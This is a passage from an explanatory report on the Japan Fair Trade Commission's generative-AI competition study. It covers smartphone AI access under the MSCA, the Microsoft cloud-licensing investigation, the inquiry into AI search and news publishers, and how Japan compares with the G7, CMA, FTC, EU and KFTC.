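The two types of conduct on phones differ in whom they put at a disadvantage. Dedicated software lets an app use the model that came with the phone, which saves the app's developer the work of supplying one and helps with security and speed. A small company might make an app that summarises recorded meetings. If the owner of the operating system lets its own recording app use the built-in model but blocks the small company's app from using it, it is discriminating between apps. If it gives both apps access but allows the software to work only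 with the built-in model, it disadvantages the developers of other models and the app developers who would rather use them.

The Commission treats this restriction on models as a potential violation only if app developers would find it hard to use another company's model through alternative software. This condition partly accommodates the model developer's reply in version 1.0. The complaint would fail if a rival model ran well with ordinary development tools.

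Version 2.0 distinguishes between a company building its own AI into a digital service and blocking outside AI from connecting to it. A company can block connections when it has a reasonable technical need, but it may break the law if it has no such need or blocks more than the need requires. A mail service could probably refuse an assistant that stores passwords insecurely, but it would have more trouble defending a ban on all outside assistants because one was insecure. Such refusals could become more important as agents spread, since an agent without access to a user's mail or calendar is of little use for arranging meetings.

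No interviewees raised specific concerns about the two types involving cloud services, but the Commission included them. By then it was already investigating Microsoft over its terms for licensing other software to customers of rival clouds. Version 2.0 also repeated the older concerns about self-preferencing, parallel conduct and talent, though the Commission had still received no comments on them.

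### Where the smartphone law applies

The Commission also enforces the Mobile Software Competition Act (MSCA), which covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It can designate a provider whose software in one of these categories averages at least 40 million monthly users in Japan. It designated Apple, Apple's subsidiary iTunes and Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* gives the date as 31 March 2025. The Act's prohibitions took full effect on 18 December 2025, four months before version 2.0.

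Four of its articles can reach generative AI:

- **Article 6** forbids unjust discrimination and other unfair treatment of app developers. It could apply if an operating system's owner denied a competing app the AI software that its own app uses.
- **Article 7** forbids the owner, among other things, to prevent other companies from using functions of the operating system with the same performance as its own software gets. There is an exception for measures needed for purposes such as cybersecurity, if the owner cannot easily achieve the purpose in another way.
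- **Article 9** forbids a designated search engine to favour its owner's goods and services in search results without good reason. This might cover an AI-written answer on the results page, but a separate chatbot is not a designated search engine.
- **Article 12** requires providers to make default settings easy to change and, for certain software, to offer a choice of products. It could help a rival AI service that competes as a browser or search engine, or for another default on the phone.

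Yamada and Shindo say that a designated provider would breach Article 6 or 7 if it engaged in the phone conduct described in version 2.0 and met the terms of those articles. The MSCA is easier for the Commission to use than the Antimonopoly Act because it does not require the Commission to define a market and prove foreclosure. But the model developer's claim that its software is separate from the operating system could matter a lot under Article 7, which protects access to functions that the operating system controls. Whether Article 7 applies may depend more on which of the phone's functions the software uses than on what the developer calls it.

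The MSCA does not cover AI in office software or cloud services. Microsoft is not a designated provider, so the Commission must use the Antimonopoly Act against it.

### The Microsoft investigation

The Commission's inspection of Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary became public on 25 February 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction*, which cited informed sources, the Commission suspected the company of telling business customers that they would have problems if they used a cloud service other than Azure. It also suspected Microsoft Japan of making its office software, Microsoft 365, unavailable on other clouds, and of charging customers more for it if they used those clouds. The last two suspicions could both be true if they concern different customers or versions of the software.

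The Commission announced the investigation on 4 March and asked outsiders for information (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan opens Microsoft cloud probe, calls for public comments*). The investigation also covers the American parent company and Microsoft Ireland Operations. GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices* lists the products involved as Windows Server, Windows Client, SQL Server, Microsoft 365 and Visual Studio. The Commission said it had not yet decided whether Microsoft had broken the law.

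None of these is a generative AI model, but the case is relevant to the Commission's study because the suspected method is the same as in the last row of the table: a company makes software that customers need, and charges them more if they run it on a competitor's cloud. Sakamaki (2026) reported in *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* that version 2.0 cited the investigation in its warning about cloud companies. If the Commission wins, it will have a recent precedent for applying the Act to AI licences. It would still have to show that customers depend on a particular model as much as they depend on Windows Server, which may be difficult while models are improving quickly and developers can switch between them.

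The investigation appears to be still open, with no reported outcome by early December 2026. When the Commission announced its earlier investigation of Google in October 2023, it also asked for outside information, which was then unusual, according to SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center. It issued its order about 18 months later. Using that case as a rough guide, a decision on Microsoft would come in the second half of 2027.

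### AI search and the news

The Commission has opened a separate inquiry into AI search services, which answer questions by summarising web pages. It announced the inquiry on 24 December 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Watchdog to Investigate AI Online Search Services* named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and LY Corp., the operator of Yahoo! Japan, as likely subjects. Sakamaki's (2025) *JFTC to scrutinize generative AI firms in survey on news-content distribution* added Anthropic to the list.

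News publishers fear that readers who get a summary will not visit the original article, reducing the publishers' revenue. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches*, their trade association also complains that Google does not distinguish between collecting pages for ordinary search and for AI search, so a newspaper cannot block one without blocking the other. The association says Google is using its strength in search to force newspapers to supply content to its AI.

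This is a different legal problem from those in versions 1.0 and 2.0. The Commission is concerned about abuse of superior bargaining position, which does not require that any competitor lose business. A newspaper that gets half its online readers from Google would risk losing them if it disappeared from Google's search results, so its consent to AI summaries may not be voluntary. A newspaper whose subscribers mostly use its own app can realistically refuse. Perplexity and OpenAI may be in a weaker position than Google to impose terms, because a newspaper that blocks them does not lose its place in Google's ordinary search results.

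On 8 July 2026 the Commission said it had begun surveying about 370 media companies on the unauthorised use of their articles and the fees they receive. It also planned hearings with companies including Google and LY Corp. If it finds clear or possible violations, it will urge the companies concerned to improve, according to Jiji Press' *Japan FTC to Conduct Media Survey over AI Article Use* (2026). This appears to be the Commission's latest public step on generative AI.

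## International cooperation and comparison with other competition regulators

Most of the concerns in the October 2024 discussion paper had already appeared in a communiqué that the Japan Fair Trade Commission agreed with foreign authorities eleven months earlier. On 8 November 2023, the Commission and a digital competition office in the Cabinet Secretariat hosted a summit in Tokyo for competition authorities and policymakers of the G7, whose meetings the European Union also attends. According to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, France began this cooperation in 2019, and the Tokyo summit produced the group's first joint communiqué on digital competition.

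### The Tokyo summit of 2023

The G7's *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023) names data, skilled engineers and computing power as the key inputs for large-scale AI. It warns that established companies controlling these inputs could restrict competition by tying products together, insisting on exclusive deals, favouring their own services, or using acquisitions or partnerships. It also warns that pricing software could help companies collude. The communiqué covers all five concerns in the JFTC's discussion paper except the narrower one about acquiring staff through partnerships.

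Kazuyuki Furuya, then the Commission's chair, told the meeting that worries about a lack of competition could grow as technology giants expanded across markets. Jiji Press' *G7、巨大IT規制で連携 生成AI、競争阻害を懸念* (2023) also reports a fear that these companies would keep newcomers out by building new technology into their existing services. Version 2.0 later treated this as a possible tie-in sale.

The authorities agreed that existing competition law applies to AI. They promised to enforce it, recruit technical staff, follow new technologies through market studies and other research, and share what they learned. They wrote that "inaction can be especially costly in these markets", but they set no deadlines and left each government to decide whether it needed new rules. The Commission kept its promise to follow new technologies by carrying out its generative AI study, and it would not break any of the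 promises if it decided not to bring a case.

### Joint work from 2024 to 2026

On 23 July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on generative AI. Japan did not take part. The four authorities warned about concentrated control of key inputs, about large companies extending their power into AI, and about partnerships that could help them do so. They favoured fair dealing, choice, and products that work with those of other companies. Each authority kept the right to make its own decisions.

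Japan's absence is weak evidence of reluctance. Canada did not sign either, and the Commission had no study of its own to draw on, since its secretary general had said only six days earlier that it was considering one. The French authority had finished its opinion on generative AI in June 2024. According to summaries of national contributions that the OECD published in December 2025, the French authority had exchanged views with the authorities it listed as having already studied the sector in depth, which were those of Portugal, the EU, the United States and the UK.

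About ten weeks later, Japan joined a similar text, the communiqué of the G7 competition summit held in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, set up a working group on AI for the summit, and the group's technical paper was the basis for the first day's talks (AGCM, *G7 Competition Authorities against AI risks*, 2024). According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the paper summarised a year of discussions among the authorities. The communiqué's principles included fair competition, open access to markets and sufficient choice (Bundeskartellamt, *G7 competition summit in Rome*).

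The G7 authorities now also warned that a company could strengthen a dominant position by "acquiring critical talent". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition guiding principles* calls this warning innovative. The Commission had published a similar concern on 2 October, the day before the summit opened. The working group had been meeting all year, so the idea may well have come from its discussions, but the timing alone cannot show who had it first.

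The Rome communiqué was no more binding than the Tokyo text. The law firm Mintz notes in *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement on AI* (2024) that it contains no specific enforcement actions or concrete policies.

In October 2025 the G7 competition authorities met in Ottawa and turned mainly to algorithmic pricing, including how to detect its unlawful uses, according to the Competition Bureau's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025). The Commission's study group had covered algorithmic pricing in 2021. The Canadian hosts' list of delegations, as reported in MLex's *Canada hosts G7 competition summit focused on digital competition* (2025), includes Japan but not the United States. G7 Research Group's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers’ Meetings* lists a communiqué for each of the Tokyo and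 Rome meetings, but for Ottawa it lists only a compendium of national approaches and an OECD paper on pricing.

The OECD's competition committee has studied the AI supply chain in stages, starting with data and moving on to cloud services and the markets that use AI (OECD). The Commission submitted a note on AI infrastructure for the committee's December 2025 meeting. It committed to exchanging views with foreign authorities and taking part in international forums, because some of the companies involved operate worldwide. It also said it would act against unlawful conduct that version 1.0 of its generative AI report had not mentioned (OECD).

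In the May declaration of the G7 (2026), issued under the French presidency, digital ministers welcomed plans for a summit on competition in AI inputs such as computing power, data, energy and talent. The Autorité de la concurrence and the French economy ministry hosted it in Paris on 4 December, according to the authority's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Energy was an addition to the three inputs named in Tokyo, which also make up the Commission's infrastructure layer. A developer that can buy enough chips may still be unable to run them if a data centre cannot get a grid connection.

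### Computing power, data and staff

The authorities describe concentration in similar terms but disagree somewhat about how serious it is. The European Commission told the OECD that a worldwide shortage and the growth of AI had made dominant companies' chips "almost indispensable". Japan reported in its note for the same meeting that Nvidia's GPUs had become easier to get and that competition was stronger in chips for inference. Both accounts can be right, because a developer may be able to buy Nvidia's chips without a long wait and still have no good alternative for training.

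South Korea's Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) published its report in 2024 under the same title as Japan's discussion paper, "Generative AI and Competition". The KFTC expected large companies to gain market power in AI infrastructure because chips and cloud computing require large upfront investments and become cheaper to supply at scale. It was also concerned about mergers and limits on access to these inputs.

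The CMA paid more attention than the JFTC to the links between companies. In an April 2024 update to its study, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA named the companies, so readers could see how often the same few appeared, whereas the Japanese reports refer to "a certain manufacturer" of GPUs and to "Company A".

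The Japanese study is most distinctive in its treatment of data, because Japanese text is scarce. The Commission became less worried than its European counterparts about the hiring of staff. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, spoke of "predatory hiring of talent" on 30 September 2024. By June 2025 the Japanese Commission had still received no reports of the kind of partnership it feared.

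### Partnerships

The CMA has examined a deal that raised this concern. In March 2024 Microsoft hired co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the other staff of Inflection AI, an American start-up with a chatbot called Pi. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection remained a separate company.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that UK merger law applied to Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, because the team and its know-how amounted to at least part of a business. It cleared the deal because few people in the UK used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and Inflection's models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft or other companies.

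The Commission would face the same two questions, whether merger law covers the deal and whether the deal harms competition, if it treated a licence and a round of hiring as a business transfer under Article 16 of the Antimonopoly Act. The British decision is a useful precedent on coverage, since the CMA looked at what the employees brought with them and did not require a purchase of shares. It is less encouraging on harm, because a start-up with very valuable engineers may have hardly any customers, and an authority would have to predict that it would have become an important competitor.

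The European Commission also thought the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but could not review it because Inflection's sales were too small for the EU's thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The Japan Fair Trade Commission can examine some deals below its notification thresholds, so it might have found a similar deal easier to review, provided it could establish that the deal transferred a business.

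When a start-up keeps its staff, an investment in it counts as a merger only if the investor gains enough influence over it. The CMA examined Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Alphabet, and concluded each time that it had no merger to review. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA imposed no remedies in these four inquiries or in its Inflection inquiry.

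The FTC instead ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2024 to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the start-ups' revenue and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The start-ups had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

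Suppose a cloud company invests 100 billion yen in a start-up, which must spend 80 billion of it on the investor's servers. The investor gets most of its money back as sales, and other cloud companies lose the chance to compete for a large customer. The start-up may still be better off, because it could not have trained its model without the investment.

The FTC's staff thought such partnerships could affect access to computing power and engineers, make it harder to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information that others could not get. They did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law. Their account of partnerships is more informative than the one in version 1.0 because the FTC could require the companies to disclose their terms. The Japanese study relied on submissions and interviews, and companies have little reason to volunteer the details of a profitable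 deal.

### Legal tools and cases

In its invitation to a symposium planned for 18 December 2026, the Commission's research centre contrasts the EU's rules set in advance with American antitrust enforcement. It places Japan between the two, with advance rules for smartphones and a separate transparency law under which platforms and government share the work of regulation (Japan Fair Trade Commission's *令和8年12月18日 第25回競争政策研究センター国際シンポジウムの御案内* (2026)).

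| Authority | Main legal tools | Cases closest to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Commission | Antimonopoly Act; MSCA for smartphone software | Microsoft's cloud licensing, under investigation since 2026 |
| European Commission | Competition and merger law; Digital Markets Act for designated platforms | Meta's WhatsApp terms; Google's use of publishers' content; Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds |
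| CMA | Competition and merger law; tailored rules for companies with "strategic market status" | Google search, including AI answers; Microsoft's business software |
| FTC | Antitrust and merger law; compulsory studies | A broad Microsoft inquiry, reported by the press in November 2024 |
| KFTC | General competition and merger law | The merger of Synopsys and Ansys |

The European Commission has gone furthest on generative AI itself. In December 2025 it opened a case against Meta over terms that kept rival AI companies from offering their chatbots through WhatsApp. Italy's authority, which already had a case open, ordered Meta that month to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary order as well. Version 2.0 of the Japanese report, which came out after both authorities had acted, describes almost exactly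 this conduct as blocking rival AI from an established service.

Two European proceedings against Google address other concerns that also exist in Japan. One, opened in December 2025, is about Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI, including AI answers in search. The other began in January 2026 under the Digital Markets Act and is meant to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. The Japan Fair Trade Commission has surveyed publishers on the first issue. It could use the MSCA to address the second, but so far it has published only its analysis of the dispute over phone software.

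The European Commission opened two investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the usual numerical thresholds.

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search, which allows the CMA to write rules for the company without first proving a violation. The designation covers AI answers on the results page but not the separate Gemini assistant. Japan's smartphone law similarly covers search engines but not chatbots. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers. Japan's newspapers want AI search and ordinary search to be separated in the same way.

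The Microsoft cases are the best direct comparison because several authorities have examined the same practice. A CMA inquiry group concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's software licensing put competing cloud providers at a disadvantage, and the CMA has since opened a strategic market status investigation into the company's business software. It normally has nine months to decide whether Microsoft is powerful enough to need special rules. The JFTC, by contrast, is investigating whether Microsoft has already broken the law, and could order it to stop the practice.

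In the United States, the clearest restriction on how a company distributes generative AI came from a Justice Department case about search. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its Gemini app, search engine and browser. In its OECD contribution, the KFTC gave the example of a merger in chip design software. It approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys in March 2025 on condition that both companies sell some assets.

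Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, is separate from the Commission's competition work, and the Commission does not enforce it. The law promotes research and the use of AI. It originally contained no penalties, but the government was due to add them in November 2026.

### Whether Japan is the more cautious regulator

Japan has been more cautious in its study than the FTC or the CMA. It started later, kept companies anonymous, did not obtain the contracts behind the large partnerships and took no position on whether the partnerships were harmful. But Version 2.0 of the study covered AI agents in April 2026, three months before the French authority issued its opinion on them (Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*).

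The regulators are harder to rank on enforcement. The Commission ordered Google to change its Android contracts in April 2025, and it inspected Microsoft's Japanese offices while Britain was still moving towards a designation in response to similar licensing terms. It also enforces advance rules for smartphones, which the FTC and the KFTC do not have. But neither of its two big cases is about a generative AI product, and the Europeans are clearly ahead on chatbots inside messaging services.

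The comparison also depends on whether one counts investigations or results. The CMA spent more than a year on Microsoft and OpenAI before deciding that it had no merger to review, and the FTC's report on partnerships led to no case against them. The two authorities learned more about these deals than they would have by only watching them, but the effect on the market was much the same.

Business at OECD, which represents employers and companies before the organisation, favours caution. It told the OECD that existing law is adequate, that premature enforcement could discourage investment in AI infrastructure, and that partnerships help smaller companies compete. This is a reasonable argument against breaking up a partnership on speculation. It is much weaker against ordering an established messaging service to admit rival chatbots, since people were using WhatsApp long before Meta had an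 AI assistant to offer on it.
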